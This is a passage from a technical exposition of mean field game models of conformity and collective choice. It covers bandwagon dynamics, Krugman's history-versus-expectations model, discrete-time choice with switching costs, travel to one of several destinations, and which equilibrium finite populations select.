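d²m/dt² − λ dm/dt + 2μm = 0

Solutions grow like e^(rt), with r = (λ ± √(λ² − 8μ))/2. If μ is at most λ²/8, both values of r are real and positive, and the population moves steadily away from the even split. Dai Pra and colleagues show that in this case each starting split has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone eventually joins the initial majority. If μ exceeds λ²/8, r is complex and paths spiral outwards. A nearly even start then has several equilibria. All end in consensus, but either side can win, and some oscillate first.

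When μ = λ² and 55 per cent of the population starts at +1, solving the full equations numerically gives three equilibria. In one, everyone moves to +1, and in another, everyone moves to −1. In the third, the share at +1 rises to 60 per cent and then falls to zero, because people join the majority for its immediate benefit while expecting it to collapse later.

The next table, also from numerical solutions, shows how uneven a population's initial split can be with either outcome still possible. For scale, the middle column gives the average time a lone dissenter would take to join an otherwise unanimous crowd if people discount at 5 per cent a year.

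| μ/λ² | Lone dissenter's average wait | Starting shares from which either option can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 89 years | none |
| 0.25 | 48 years | 49–51% |
| 1 | 16 years | 40–60% |
| 4 | 6.4 years | 26–74% |
| 100 | 1.1 years | 6–94% |

At ordinary discount rates, the model has a single path only when choices change very slowly. If people can switch within a year or two, almost any majority can lose in the model.

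### Why a winning majority might break up

With constant mobility, no population oscillates forever. Dai Pra and colleagues prove this geometrically. When the points (z, m) in a small patch move according to the equations, the patch's area grows at rate λ. A permanent cycle would be a closed loop that no path can cross, so the area inside it would have to stay the same, which contradicts this growth.

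A variant of the model makes mobility depend on the crowd by replacing μ with μ(1 + εσm), where ε lies between 0 and 1. Joining a majority becomes harder and leaving one becomes easier, and both effects grow with the size of the majority. With ε = 0.5 and 90 per cent of people at +1, the cost of switching into the majority is 2.3 times the cost of switching out of it at the same rate. A fashionable neighbourhood is a bit like this, since newcomers struggle to find a flat and people who leave find a buyer easily.

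Near the even split, the new term is negligible, so the threshold λ²/8 is unchanged. But the growth rate of a patch's area is now λ − εμ(|z| − mz), which can be negative when incentives are strong, so the argument against closed loops fails. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, Dai Pra and colleagues find a permanent cycle once μ exceeds 4.558, about 146 times the λ²/8 threshold of 0.031.

The explanation for the cycles starts with a population close to consensus at +1. The few agents still at −1 face a high cost of joining, so the majority is about to stop growing. Agents are patient relative to how fast they can move, and they care about which side will be ahead later. If they expect the majority to change, they do better by leaving early, while +1 is still large and the cost of leaving is low. Enough of them leave to bring about the change they expected, and the same thing then happens at −1.

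The evidence for the cycle is numerical, and Dai Pra and colleagues say they lack a full proof. The cycle is also only one of several equilibria, because above the second threshold agents can reach either consensus from every starting split. The model therefore shows only that rational conformists could oscillate forever. The model also requires ε to be positive, whereas popular software often gets easier to adopt as guides and experienced colleagues multiply.

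Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, add something more ordinary to the version with constant mobility: people also switch at random, at some rate s in each direction. In the notation used here, their results give two thresholds:

- Below μ = λs + 2s², every population drifts to an even split.
- Above that value a lasting majority can form, and it belongs to whichever side started ahead.
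- Once μ is larger by a further λ²/8, nearly even populations have several equilibria again.

If people discount at 5 per cent a year and switch at random once a decade on average, the thresholds are 0.0250 and 0.0253. There is practically no range in which majorities last and expectations are irrelevant. (Consensus is no longer complete either. At μ = 0.1 the lasting majority is 80 per cent.)

Höfer and Soner also prove that if people care only about their long-run average payoff, with no discounting, there are infinitely many permanent cycles around the even split when μ exceeds 2s². Even slight discounting rules these cycles out. The difference may be invisible in practice, because at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a small oscillation takes about 28 years to double in size.

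### History or expectations

Economists had encountered these spirals almost thirty years earlier, in a debate about why some regions industrialise and others do not. In *History vs. Expectations*, a 1989 working paper published in a journal in 1991, Krugman noted that theorists gave two incompatible answers. Some held that the outcome depends on history, because workers drift towards whichever industry currently pays more. Others held that it depends on expectations, because an industry grows if everyone believes it will. Krugman objected to the first answer because the only reason for workers to drift slowly is that moving is costly, and people who pay to move will consider future wages as well as current ones.

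In Krugman's model one industry pays a fixed wage and the other pays more as its workforce L grows. Wages are equal at L*, and b is the rise in the wage gap per additional worker. Let q be the value of working in the growing industry instead of the other, r the interest rate and γ the speed of adjustment. Then

dL/dt = γq

dq/dt = rq − b(L − L*)

These equations have the same form as the linearised bandwagon model, with bγ in place of 2μ. If r² < 4bγ, paths spiral, and the economy can specialise in either industry, depending on expectations, when it starts within a range around L* that Krugman calls the overlap. When it starts outside this range, history determines which industry it specialises in.

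History is more likely than expectations to decide the outcome when interest rates are high, gains from numbers are weak and adjustment is slow. Krugman's numerical example sets r = 0.1, b = 1 and L* at half the workforce. The overlap disappears at γ = 0.0025, and solving the equations for γ = 0.01 gives an overlap from 35 to 65 per cent of the workforce. Krugman credits Matsuyama (1991) with first noticing the spirals. In *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, Matsuyama also found that self-fulfilling expectations often allow an economy to escape from a preindustrial state.

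The overlap also contains stranger equilibria. Workers may stay in the lower-paid industry because they all believe that, at some unpredictable moment, everybody else will start moving into it. Krugman thought most such stories fairly silly but found nothing in the model to exclude them. This is a reason to treat the overlap as the range where the model no longer predicts the outcome, not as evidence that beliefs can be steered at will.

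In *History and Coordination Failure*, Adserà and Ray raised a more damaging objection. Suppose the benefits of a larger workforce arrive with a lag, even a tiny one. The first people to move into the weaker region then earn less for a while. If moving will cost no more later, each of them is better off waiting until returns have risen. But if everyone waits, returns never rise. Adserà and Ray prove that in their model, however patient people are, the outcome then depends entirely on initial conditions. Expectations can overcome history only if moving becomes more expensive as others move, which gives people a reason not to wait.

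Krugman's model meets this condition because its moving costs rise with the number of people who move at once. The bandwagon model with constant mobility has no such crowding, but delay is still costly because an agent who waits must either switch at a higher rate, which costs disproportionately more, or risk being on the wrong side for longer. Before relying on expectations in a real case, the analyst should therefore ask what a person loses by waiting. In Adserà and Ray's example, early settlers in the American West paid far more than those who later came by train, so waiting was attractive. A free introductory offer that ends once a product is popular discourages waiting.

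Differences between people may also narrow the role of expectations. In *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann use a version of Matsuyama's model to argue that economists overstate the number of equilibria when they assume identical agents. Expectations may also matter less when moving is easy. Oyama's *Agglomeration under forward-looking expectations* models migration between several countries and finds that, when friction is small enough, exactly one state is both reachable from everywhere and impossible to leave.

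### A version in discrete time

Data are usually recorded by month or year, so a discrete-time model is more convenient. Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny (2016), in *Collective Stochastic Discrete Choice Problems*, point out that two standard models each lack a needed feature. In the economist John Rust's model, people look ahead and choose again in every period, but they don't influence one another. Brock and Durlauf's model includes this influence, but people choose only once.

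To combine them, suppose a person enters period t holding option x and chooses option a, which may be the same one. Switching costs c, she draws new tastes every period, and she multiplies next period's payoffs by a discount factor δ. Apart from taste, option a is worth

v_t(a, x) = ha + Jam_t − c·1[a ≠ x] + δV_{t+1}(a)

where 1[a ≠ x] is 1 if she switches and 0 if she stays. With the extreme-value tastes used earlier for several options, the value of entering the period with x is, up to a constant,

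V_t(x) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βv_t(a, x))

and the choice probabilities are

P_t(a | x) = exp(βv_t(a, x)) / Σ_b exp(βv_t(b, x))

If s_t is the share choosing +1 in period t, so that m_t = 2s_t − 1, consistency requires in every period

s_t = s_{t−1}P_t(+1 | +1) + (1 − s_{t−1})P_t(+1 | −1)

If c is zero, it makes no difference which option a person holds, so the future doesn't affect her decision. Each period then repeats the static model, m = tanh(βh + βJm).

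Switching costs change the critical interaction strength. Let h = 0, and let k be the share of people who repeat their last choice minus the share who switch, measured at an even split. With these tastes k = tanh(βc/2). Suppose +1 has a small permanent lead m. It pays 2Jm more than −1 in each period, and a fraction k of any advantage carries over to the next, so choosing +1 is worth A = 2Jm/(1 − δk) more in total. The lead that results is km + (β/2)(1 − k²)A. Setting this equal to m gives the critical value

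βJ = (1 − δk)/(1 + k)

Suppose three quarters of people repeat their choice when the population is evenly split, so that k = 0.5. The critical value of βJ is then 0.67 for myopic people (δ = 0) and 0.37 for people with δ = 0.9, compared with 1 when switching is free. An analyst who estimated βJ = 0.5 and applied the static threshold of 1 would conclude that no lasting majority could form, but with δ = 0.9, majorities of 85 per cent on either side are self-sustaining.

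Expectations can also overturn an initial majority here. In an example with β = 1, J = 0.5 and the same k and δ, 31 per cent of people start at +1. In one equilibrium, that share falls to 15 per cent. In another, it rises to 32, 35, 42, 52, 62, 71 and 77 per cent in successive periods and approaches 85 per cent. Myopic people with the same tastes and costs would end up evenly split.

### Solving the equations, and cycles that are not there

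The method is the one used for the game with a deadline, except that the guess is now a whole path:

1. Choose a long horizon T and guess a path m₁, …, m_T.
2. Set the value after T to zero and work backwards through the value equation, using the guessed path.
3. Work forwards from the known initial share, using the resulting choice probabilities, to get a new path.
4. Move the guess part of the way towards the new path, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two agree.
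5. Repeat with a longer horizon and with different first guesses.

A finite horizon can stand in for an infinite one when people discount the future. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) approximates the equilibria of the infinite game with those of finite games, which converge to them as the horizon grows. The first guess matters more than the cutoff. If J is positive, a higher guessed path always produces a higher new path. Starting from "everyone chooses +1 in every period" therefore leads down to the highest equilibrium, and starting from "everyone chooses −1" leads up to the lowest. If both arrive at the same path, it is the only equilibrium for that horizon.

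When people avoid the crowd, the guesses can alternate as the commuters' predictions did, and an analyst can easily mistake this for a real cycle. In an example with the same numbers but J = −1, the new path completely replaces the guess in each round. A guess of 51 per cent at +1 in all periods produces a path that settles at about 47 per cent. Using that path as the next guess gives about 57 per cent, and the rounds end up alternating between roughly 98 and 2 per cent. The only constant equilibrium is an even split, and the guesses converge to it if they move only a quarter of the way towards the new path in each round.

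The alternation takes place between rounds of calculation, not between periods in the model. Neither path is an equilibrium, since people who expected 98 per cent would produce 2 per cent. A real cycle is a single path that rises and falls over time and that steps 2 and 3 leave unchanged. Partial adjustment does not hide such a path, because averaging a path with itself gives the same path.

Even a path that passes this test over a long horizon may not repeat forever. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) reports that simulations in a related class of games often converge to cycles, but warns that a long transient or a slow drift can look almost periodic. Establishing a cycle requires solving directly for a path along which both the population's shares and people's values return exactly to their starting points. The bandwagon model's slowly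 widening oscillations would not meet this requirement, although they might look perfectly regular in a plot of the first few decades.

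## Travelling to one of several destinations while staying with the group

In the last two sections, agents switched options in a single jump, but reaching an option often takes time. A swarm of bees has to fly to its new nest, and a voter's opinion may drift for months before she settles on a candidate. Salhab and colleagues model such choices as movement through physical space or a space of opinions. Each agent starts somewhere and must be at one of several destinations by a deadline T. Along the way, the model penalizes her for effort and for being far from the group's average position.

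On a line, an agent at position x who makes effort u moves at speed ax + bu, where a describes how she would drift without effort. Her cost is

∫₀ᵀ [(q/2)(x − x̄)² + (r/2)u²] dt + (C/2)·(distance to the nearest destination at T)²

Here x̄ is the average position of all agents, q is the social weight and r is the weight on effort. The penalty C is large, and Salhab and colleagues prove that every agent finishes arbitrarily close to a destination if C is large enough. The agents want to stay near the group while travelling, but they get no reward for finishing where most others finish. Other agents' destinations matter to an agent only because those destinations determine where the group travels.

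Each agent minimises her own cost. (In a cooperative version by Salhab, Le Ny and Malhamé (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice*, agents minimise the total cost, and Toumi, Malhamé and Le Ny (2024), in *Social Optima of a Linear Quadratic Collective Choice Model under Congestion*, let cooperating agents keep away from the average.)

### From a guessed path to a split

As in the game with a deadline, the analyst starts from a guess and checks whether it reproduces itself:

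1. Guess the path x̄(t) that the average position will follow.
2. For each destination, find the cheapest way to get there while staying near the guessed path. This is a standard tracking problem, which the analyst solves with differential equations that run backwards from T.
3. Compare the costs. The starting positions from which a given destination is cheapest form its basin.
4. Average the paths that all the agents then take, and check whether the result is the guessed path.

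If all agents have the same costs and dynamics, the difference in cost between two destinations changes linearly with the starting position, so the boundaries between basins are straight lines in a plane, or single points on a line.

The guess is harder to handle because a path consists of infinitely many numbers. Salhab and colleagues avoid guessing the path directly by first fixing the share of agents who go to each destination. Each agent is pulled towards the group's average position in proportion to her distance from it, and these pulls cancel across the group. The average therefore moves as a lone agent with no social concern (q = 0) would if she started at the average starting point and headed for the average of the chosen destinations. Each split of the population allows only one such path. With three destinations, the analyst needs to guess only two shares, which determine the third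 share and the whole path.

The consistency condition now requires the split that agents expect to match the split that their basins produce. A large population whose starting positions vary smoothly always has at least one equilibrium. A finite population may have none, because the number of agents in a basin changes in whole steps. With two destinations, this happens only if expecting more agents at a destination makes fewer want to go there. The dynamics can have this effect in two or more dimensions, but never on a line. When they do, a large population has exactly one equilibrium, but some finite populations have none.

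For two destinations, the analyst can find a split by repeated substitution if the response rises with the expected share, and by bisection if it falls. For more destinations, Salhab and colleagues use Broyden's method, a variant of Newton's method that takes less computation. Finding every equilibrium of a finite population requires checking every possible split, and 600 agents can divide among three destinations in 180,901 ways.

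### A worked case on a line

Suppose the destinations are at −1 and +1, agents move at velocity u (so a = 0 and b = 1), and each agent must end exactly at one of the destinations. The average final position is then the mean choice m. If the average starting position is 0, the average position moves from 0 to m at constant speed, x̄(t) = mt/T.

Let y be an agent's distance from the average. On her cheapest path y satisfies d²y/dt² = (q/r)y, starting at x₀ and ending at 1 − m or −1 − m. Solving this for both endings and subtracting the costs shows that going to +1 is cheaper by

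2rκ(x₀ + Gm) / (T sinh κ)

with κ = T√(q/r) and G = cosh κ − sinh κ/κ. An agent therefore goes to +1 if x₀ > −Gm. If everyone else is going to +1, G is how far on the wrong side of the midpoint an agent can start and still join them.

The deadline, the social weight and the effort penalty affect the split only through κ. With more time, moving takes less effort, as in the game with a deadline, but here the penalty for being apart from the group also accumulates for longer. Doubling T therefore has the same effect on the split as quadrupling q.

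Suppose the starting positions are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, consistency requires

m = 2Φ(Gm/σ) − 1

This is the same as the static model with normally distributed tastes, except that G is the interaction strength and starting positions replace tastes. An even split is always an equilibrium, and there are also two lopsided equilibria if G > 1.253σ.

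| κ | G | Several equilibria if σ is below | Larger group when σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 1.7 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 62% |
| 1.8 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 85% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 6.73 | 5.37 | practically 100% |

When σ = 1, the critical value of κ is 1.69. Raising κ from 1.69 to 2 takes only 18 per cent more time, but it changes an even split into near-unanimity.

At κ = 2, even agents who start at −1 travel to +1 when the group does. With T = 1, r = 1 and q = 4, an agent who stays at −1 throughout makes no effort but incurs a cost of 4.44 for being away from the group. Her best path that ends at −1 goes about halfway to the centre with the others and then turns back, for a total cost of 3.40. The total cost of going to +1 is 2.51. Only agents who start below −1.81 end at −1.

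### When the starting positions allow only one outcome

If the average starting position is μ instead of 0, the condition becomes

m = 2Φ((Gm + Sμ)/σ) − 1, with S = sinh κ/κ

The term Sμ has the same role as the private payoff h. A group that starts closer to one destination is biased towards it, and a large enough bias removes the equilibrium on the other side. At κ = 2 and σ = 1, this happens once μ is more than about 0.18 from the midpoint. At that distance, 57 per cent of agents start on the favoured side.

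Salhab and colleagues prove that, with two destinations and normally distributed starts in any number of dimensions, there is only one equilibrium if the starts are spread widely enough or if their average lies outside a strip between two parallel boundaries. On the line, the condition on spread gives the exact threshold, G = 1.253σ. The condition on the average is much stricter than necessary. At κ = 2 and σ = 1, it guarantees a single equilibrium only when μ is more than 1.59 from the midpoint, although there is already only one beyond 0.18. A group that starts well inside the strip can therefore have only one equilibrium, as it does here at μ = 0.5, so the theorem does not establish the paper's claim that such a group can anticipate several outcomes.

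The paper's example has 500 agents in a plane, with destinations at (−20, 0) and (20, 0). The agents' starting positions have a standard deviation of about 3.9 in each direction, and the strip runs from −15 to 15 along the horizontal axis. When the average start is (18, 5), outside the strip, everyone goes to the right-hand destination. When it is (0.5, 5), the paper reports three equilibria, with 89, 40 and 0 per cent going left. These percentages cannot all be right, because no response curve based on a normal distribution crosses the 45-degree line at all three. If 89 and 40 are correct, the third should be about 18. The example is still evidence that a group that starts near the centre can split in several ways, but it is weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

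### Changing the social weight and the cost of effort

Another set of simulations has 600 agents and three destinations. When the agents know one another's exact starting positions, one of several equilibria sends 564 of them (94 per cent) to the first destination, 11 to the second and 25 to the third. When they know only the distribution from which the starting positions were drawn, the corresponding calculation gives 91.6, 2.6 and 5.8 per cent. The starting positions of the 600 agents differ a little from that distribution.

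Salhab and colleagues then vary the social weight q. At q = 0, 75 per cent of agents go to the third destination and 25 per cent to the second. The share going to the third destination rises to 84 per cent at q = 4 and 100 per cent at q = 6.

Raising r, the weight on effort, has the opposite effect. With q = 14 and r = 3, every agent goes to the third destination. At r = 30 some agents leave the majority for the first destination, which takes them less effort to reach, and at r = 60 another group goes to the second. The line example shows why the effects are opposite, since κ depends on q/r. This ratio falls from 4.7 to 0.23 as r rises from 3 to 60. With a finite penalty C, a higher r also makes agents stop farther from their destinations.

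These comparisons would be more convincing if the paper listed every equilibrium at each setting. It reports only one for each, so part of the difference between two settings could come from which equilibrium the calculation reached.

### What each agent has to know

Salhab and colleagues prove that these strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium when a finite population follows them, and that ε goes to zero as the population grows.

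To follow her strategy, an agent needs to know her own position and enough about the others to predict the average path. In the finite version, she needs to know everyone's starting position. In a large population, the distribution of starting positions is enough, and agents don't need to observe or contact one another on the way.

The average starting position alone would not be enough, although it is in the standard games of this type, which have a single destination. At κ = 2, two populations can both start at 0 on average and have different sets of equilibria. If σ = 1 there are three, and if σ = 2 there is only the even split. When there are several, agents also need a shared understanding of which one to follow. Salhab and colleagues suggest that they might expect the one with the lowest total cost, but nothing in the theorem makes them do so. (How a finite population ends up at one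 equilibrium is the subject of the next section.)

People may also have preferences that their starting position does not capture. A teenager deciding whether to smoke, for example, may be under pressure from her parents. Salhab and colleagues represent this by letting the final penalty C differ between agents and destinations, with a lower penalty for a destination the agent favours. They also let agents' dynamics differ. Agents then also need to know how these characteristics are distributed, the boundaries between basins become curved, and finding an equilibrium no longer reduces to finding a split. Salhab and colleagues still prove that an equilibrium exists, but only under a condition that in general requires a short enough deadline.

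### When agents can change destination on the way

In the model so far, an agent can choose her destination before she sets off and never has a reason to reconsider. This describes an election campaign poorly, because a scandal or a debate can change a voter's mind. In *Collective Stochastic Discrete Choice Problems*, Salhab and colleagues therefore add independent random noise to each agent's motion. They call the result a Min-LQG game, where LQG stands for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and "Min" refers to the choice of the nearest destination at the end.

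An agent who commits to a destination too early may waste effort if chance later carries her towards another. Her best strategy is to blend the efforts she would make for each destination:

u = Σ_j w_j u_j, with w_j proportional to g_j exp(−ηV_j)

Here u_j is the best effort if j were the only destination, and V_j is the expected remaining cost in that case. The probability g_j is her chance of finishing nearest to j if she aimed only for j from now on. On a line, η = b²/(r × noise²), where noise is the size of the random pushes. In more dimensions, the formula holds only if effort is penalized least in the directions where the noise is strongest, in a fixed proportion.

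The weights have the same logistic form as in the static model, with η as the choice sharpness, but here the form follows from planning under random motion rather than from assumed logistic tastes. The factor g_j acts as an extra cost of −ln(g_j)/η for the risk of committing early. In the paper's main example, with b = 0.2, r = 5 and a noise level of 1.5, this extra cost is 195 for a destination the agent would reach only half the time and 3 for one she would reach 99 per cent of the time.

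If one destination's adjusted cost is 500 lower than the other's, it gets a weight of 86 per cent. At a noise level of 3 the weight would be 61 per cent, and at 5 it would be 54 per cent. Halfway between two equally good destinations, the efforts towards each largely cancel, so the agent makes little effort until random motion brings her closer to one of them. As the deadline approaches, nearly all the weight shifts to the nearest destination.

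The paper also interprets the weights as the probabilities with which an agent would choose each destination at that moment, although she makes the blended effort rather than picking one at random. Rezaei Lori and Grover support this interpretation by showing that, in the equilibrium with an even split, the weight on a destination satisfies the same equation and final condition as the probability of ending nearest to it. An agent with a weight of 86 per cent on one destination therefore has an 86 per cent chance of ending nearest to it.

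The share of a large population that ends up near each destination is still predictable, even though no one can know in advance where a particular agent will go. The analyst again searches for a split, or for one split per type of agent if there are several types. For each guess, the analyst now has to solve a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the distribution of positions drifts and spreads, and then find the share of agents nearest to each destination at the deadline. For identical agents with two destinations on a line, Salhab and colleagues find a solution by bisection.

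Their main example has destinations at −10 and 10, a deadline of 2, and starting positions with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, so 38 per cent of agents start closer to −10. With a social weight of 0.1, 39 per cent finish at −10. Raising the weight to 10 reduces that share to 20 per cent, and raising it to 20 reduces it to 2 per cent. There is only one equilibrium for weights up to 20, but there are three above about 21. As in the static model, almost all agents can make the same choice even when the social weight is too low for a second stable outcome to exist.

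Rezaei Lori and Grover use the same parameters but start the population at an average of 0. The even split is then the only equilibrium up to a social weight of 13.78. At a weight of 15, there are also equilibria with 76 per cent of the population on one side or the other. The small initial lean of 0.3 therefore raises the social weight above which there is more than one equilibrium by about half, from 13.78 to 21.

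Without noise, the earlier method gives thresholds of about 12.4 for the centred population and 19 for the leaning one. Adding the noise back raises both by only about a tenth, but stronger noise can change the outcome greatly. With a social weight of 20, the share finishing at −10 rises from 2 per cent to 28 per cent when the noise level doubles from 1.5 to 3, and to 46 per cent when it reaches 5. Random motion then affects where people finish more than their starting positions or the pull of the group do.

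The exact thresholds come from numerical solutions. Rezaei Lori and Grover prove that lopsided equilibria exist once the social weight is large enough to make the even split unstable, but their proof does not establish that the change happens at a single value or that there are exactly two such equilibria. Stability in their sense also concerns repeated guesses about the final split, not whether a population already on its way would return to its path after a disturbance.

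The ε-Nash result also holds for the version with random motion, and an agent still needs only her own current position and the initial distribution of the others. But Salhab and colleagues warn that in a finite group, errors in the predicted average build up over time, so they suggest that agents communicate occasionally to update their estimate of where the group is.

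## Which equilibrium a finite population reaches

With an infinite population, the deadline game has three equilibria when it lasts for T = 1 and 55 per cent of agents start at +1. In these equilibria, 84, 44 or 23 per cent of agents finish at +1. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the same game has exactly one equilibrium when the number of players is finite and each can see what the others currently hold. Some equilibria of the infinite game are therefore not close to any finite equilibrium, and an analyst can use the finite game to rule them out.

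### Why the initial majority wins

A game with three players shows the mechanism. Two start at +1 and one at −1, and each is rewarded at the deadline for agreeing with the other two on average. If one of the pair switched, she would form a new pair with the third player and gain nothing, so neither of them ever switches. With time s left, the lone player gains 2/(1 + s) by joining the pair, and she switches at that rate. At T = 2, she joins before the deadline with probability 89 per cent. By contrast, an infinite population that also starts with two thirds at +1 has three equilibria at T = 2, and the majority reverses in two of them.

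The proof for any number of players works backwards from the deadline. Just before the deadline, a player who agrees with most of the others would lose by switching. Her advantage from staying may be smaller at earlier times, but Cecchin and colleagues show that it cannot reach zero, because it changes at a rate at most proportional to its size. Members of the majority therefore never switch, and the majority can only grow. In a reversed equilibrium, members of the majority leave because they expect one another to leave, but a player who can see that nobody has left yet has no reason to go first.

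The result thus depends on players watching one another. If everyone instead follows the plan from a reversed equilibrium without looking at the others, no one in a large population can gain more than a small ε by departing from it, as with any mean field equilibrium. An analyst who discards the reversed outcomes therefore assumes that people can observe the current shares and would respond if these differed from what they expected.

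The actual starting majority, rather than the expected one, determines which equilibrium the population reaches. If each of 100 players independently starts at +1 with probability 55 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that fewer than half start at +1 and the population reaches the −1 equilibrium. With 1,000 players, that chance is below 0.1 per cent.

### The master equation and its entropy solution

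Cecchin and colleagues describe the limit of the finite games with a master equation. Its solution gives the value of each position at every time and for every state of the population, whereas the earlier equations followed one expected path. Let Z(s, m) be the advantage of holding +1 when time s remains and the mean choice is m. For the deadline game the master equation reduces to

∂Z/∂s + ∂/∂m (mZ|Z|/2 − Z²/2) = 0, with Z(0, m) = 2m

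This is a conservation law, the type of equation engineers use to model traffic. Each mean field equilibrium follows a curve through the plane of s and m, called a characteristic. When more than half a unit of time remains, some of these curves cross, so the equation gives several values of Z at the same point. In traffic, the curves cross when fast cars catch up with slow ones, and the density of cars then jumps at the back of the queue.

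When solutions are allowed to jump, the equation can have more than one. The entropy solution is the one in which characteristics starting at the deadline run into the jump from both sides and none emerge from it. *Remarks on potential mean field games* (2024) traces the name to the principle that physical entropy must increase with time. In the deadline game, the jump lies at the even split. With one unit of time left, Z is about 0.76 when slightly more than half the population holds +1 and about −0.76 when slightly less than half does. The first case leads to 81 per cent of the population at +1, and the second to 19 per cent.

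Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite games converge to this solution. For starting splits at least a fixed distance from even, players' values differ from those in the limit by at most C/N, where N is the number of players and C is a constant. The expected gap between a player's actual path and her path in the limit is at most C/√N, with a different C. Paths converge more slowly because the average of N independent choices fluctuates by about 1/√N. Multiplying the number of players by a hundred reduces the bound on values to a hundredth and the bound on paths to a tenth. We cannot calculate from the theorem how many players are enough, because it gives no value for either constant and both grow without limit as the start approaches an even split.

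The theorem makes no prediction when the population starts exactly evenly split. In simulations from this start, each side wins half the time, and the equilibrium in which the population stays evenly split does not occur.

The initial majority also wins when people are rewarded for agreement throughout and not only at the deadline. Bayraktar and Zhang show that, however many mean field equilibria this game has, finite populations approach only the one that comes from the entropy solution. The other equilibria would require members of the majority to leave it. The proof assumes that nobody switches involuntarily. With a background switching rate between 0 and 1/2, a finite population can cross the even split by chance, and Bayraktar and Zhang leave that case open.

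### A function that the population maximises

The same selection follows from a potential, a single function of the whole population's behaviour whose slopes match individuals' incentives. For the deadline game it is M²/2 minus the average cost of effort, where M is the final mean choice. At T = 1 with 55 per cent starting at +1, the potential is 0.085 in the equilibrium that ends at 84 per cent, 0.009 in the one that ends at 23 per cent and −0.005 in the one that ends at 44 per cent. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite population always approaches the equilibrium with the highest potential if the population does not start evenly split.

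The potential contains M²/2, whereas the population's average payoff contains M². The potential leaves out half the gain from agreement because someone who joins the majority counts her own gain but not the gain she gives others. The equilibrium with the highest potential can therefore differ from the one with the highest average payoff. Cecchin and colleagues cite a related model by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom in which the finite games do not approach the equilibrium with the lowest cost to a typical player.

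For games with more than two options, Cecchin and Delarue (2020), in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games*, add common noise, meaning random shocks that move many agents at once. They consider finite games the most convincing basis for selection but found the limit difficult to take. With enough common noise, the infinite game has a single equilibrium. As the shocks shrink to nothing, the equilibria that remain are those with the highest potential. But the noise has to take a special form, with an extra push that keeps every option in use, and Cecchin and Delarue had to redesign the game so that it still had a potential with the noise added. Their result is good evidence for the rule, but weaker evidence that ordinary shocks to a real population would have the same effect.

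Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, return to finite games, this time with agents who move through space. They add up the agents' equilibrium conditions and find that the average position moves as if a single planner had chosen its path. The planner's objective is the potential plus a term of size 1/N, so large populations again end up on a path that gives the potential its best value. For almost every starting average, there is only one such path. In symmetric examples with several such paths, each is equally likely.

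This result does not cover the previous section's model, in which agents travel to one of several destinations. Cecchin and Dianetti allow a complicated dependence on the average, but they require an agent's cost to be quadratic in her own position, which rules out a reward for reaching the nearest of two points. Which equilibrium a finite group of travellers reaches is therefore still an open question.

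Finite games can also have more equilibria than their limit. Graber (2025), in *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium*, constructs a game that has one mean field equilibrium, but whose finite version also has an equilibrium in which half the players expect one outcome and half expect the opposite. Each player responds to everyone except herself, and in this game that omission is enough to sustain the split. An analyst should therefore check that the finite game has a unique equilibrium before using it to select among the limit's equilibria.

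### Private types: evidence from simulations

There is no such proof for the version of the deadline game in which half the agents have a private preference of strength ε for +1 and the other half have one for −1. Dai Pra and colleagues solved the finite game numerically, which requires 1,024 equations for 30 players and 3,844 for 60. With 30 players, they averaged 100 simulated runs for each setting. The final majority was always on the same side as the initial one, but its size changed unexpectedly with the horizon.

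Dai Pra and colleagues start 62.5 per cent of players at +1 and set ε to 0.52. At short horizons, the population ends with between 62 and 69 per cent at +1, fairly close to its starting split. At longer horizons it moves to a large majority at +1, and near T = 8.9 it drops to an almost even split. At that horizon the two competing equilibria have 99 and 50 per cent at +1. They attribute the gradual change in the simulations to the small number of players.

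They conjecture that, among the equilibria that keep the initial majority, the population reaches the one that is best for people whose type opposes it. The payoffs fit this conjecture well. At T = 8.9, the opposing type gets 0.396 on average in either equilibrium. With less time, they do better in the large majority, because most of them start at +1 and leaving greatly reduces their payoff, while with more time they do better by following their own preference. But the average payoff of the whole population is 0.91 in the large majority and 0.43 in the even split, so the population loses more than half its average payoff when it switches to the even split.

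In a further set of simulations with 60 players, the average outcome was close to the conjectured equilibrium in all twelve cases. When 55 per cent started at +1, the final share was 90 per cent for ε = 0.45 and 52 per cent for ε = 0.5, although both kinds of equilibrium exist at both values. (The paper gives the horizon for these two runs as 1, but its predicted values are those for T = 2.)

Dai Pra and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the two types to two players, where the favoured player decides the direction of the majority and the other decides its size. But people of the opposing type do not act as a bloc, and none of them has a reason to minimise their joint cost. Another explanation uses the potential, which in this game equals the average payoff minus M²/2. Calculated for each equilibrium, it selects the same one as the conjecture in all twelve cases, and it predicts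 the drop to an almost even split at about T = 8.3. With 30 players, the change is too gradual to distinguish 8.3 from 8.9, but simulations with more players at horizons between the two could show which rule is right.

### Populations that keep making mistakes

Players in these games look ahead to a deadline. Another approach, begun by three papers in 1993, models people who keep responding to current choices indefinitely but sometimes err. In Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, errors that lose more payoff are rarer, as in the logistic model. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and in Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, people err with a small fixed probability, however much payoff they lose. In all three, errors eventually carry a finite population out of any equilibrium, so the question is which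 equilibrium it occupies most of the time. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as errors become very rare.

For the two-option model with redrawn tastes, we can calculate the long-run probability of each mean choice m. It is roughly proportional to exp(N·V(m)), where

V(m) = Km²/2 + βhm + S(m)

with K = βJ and

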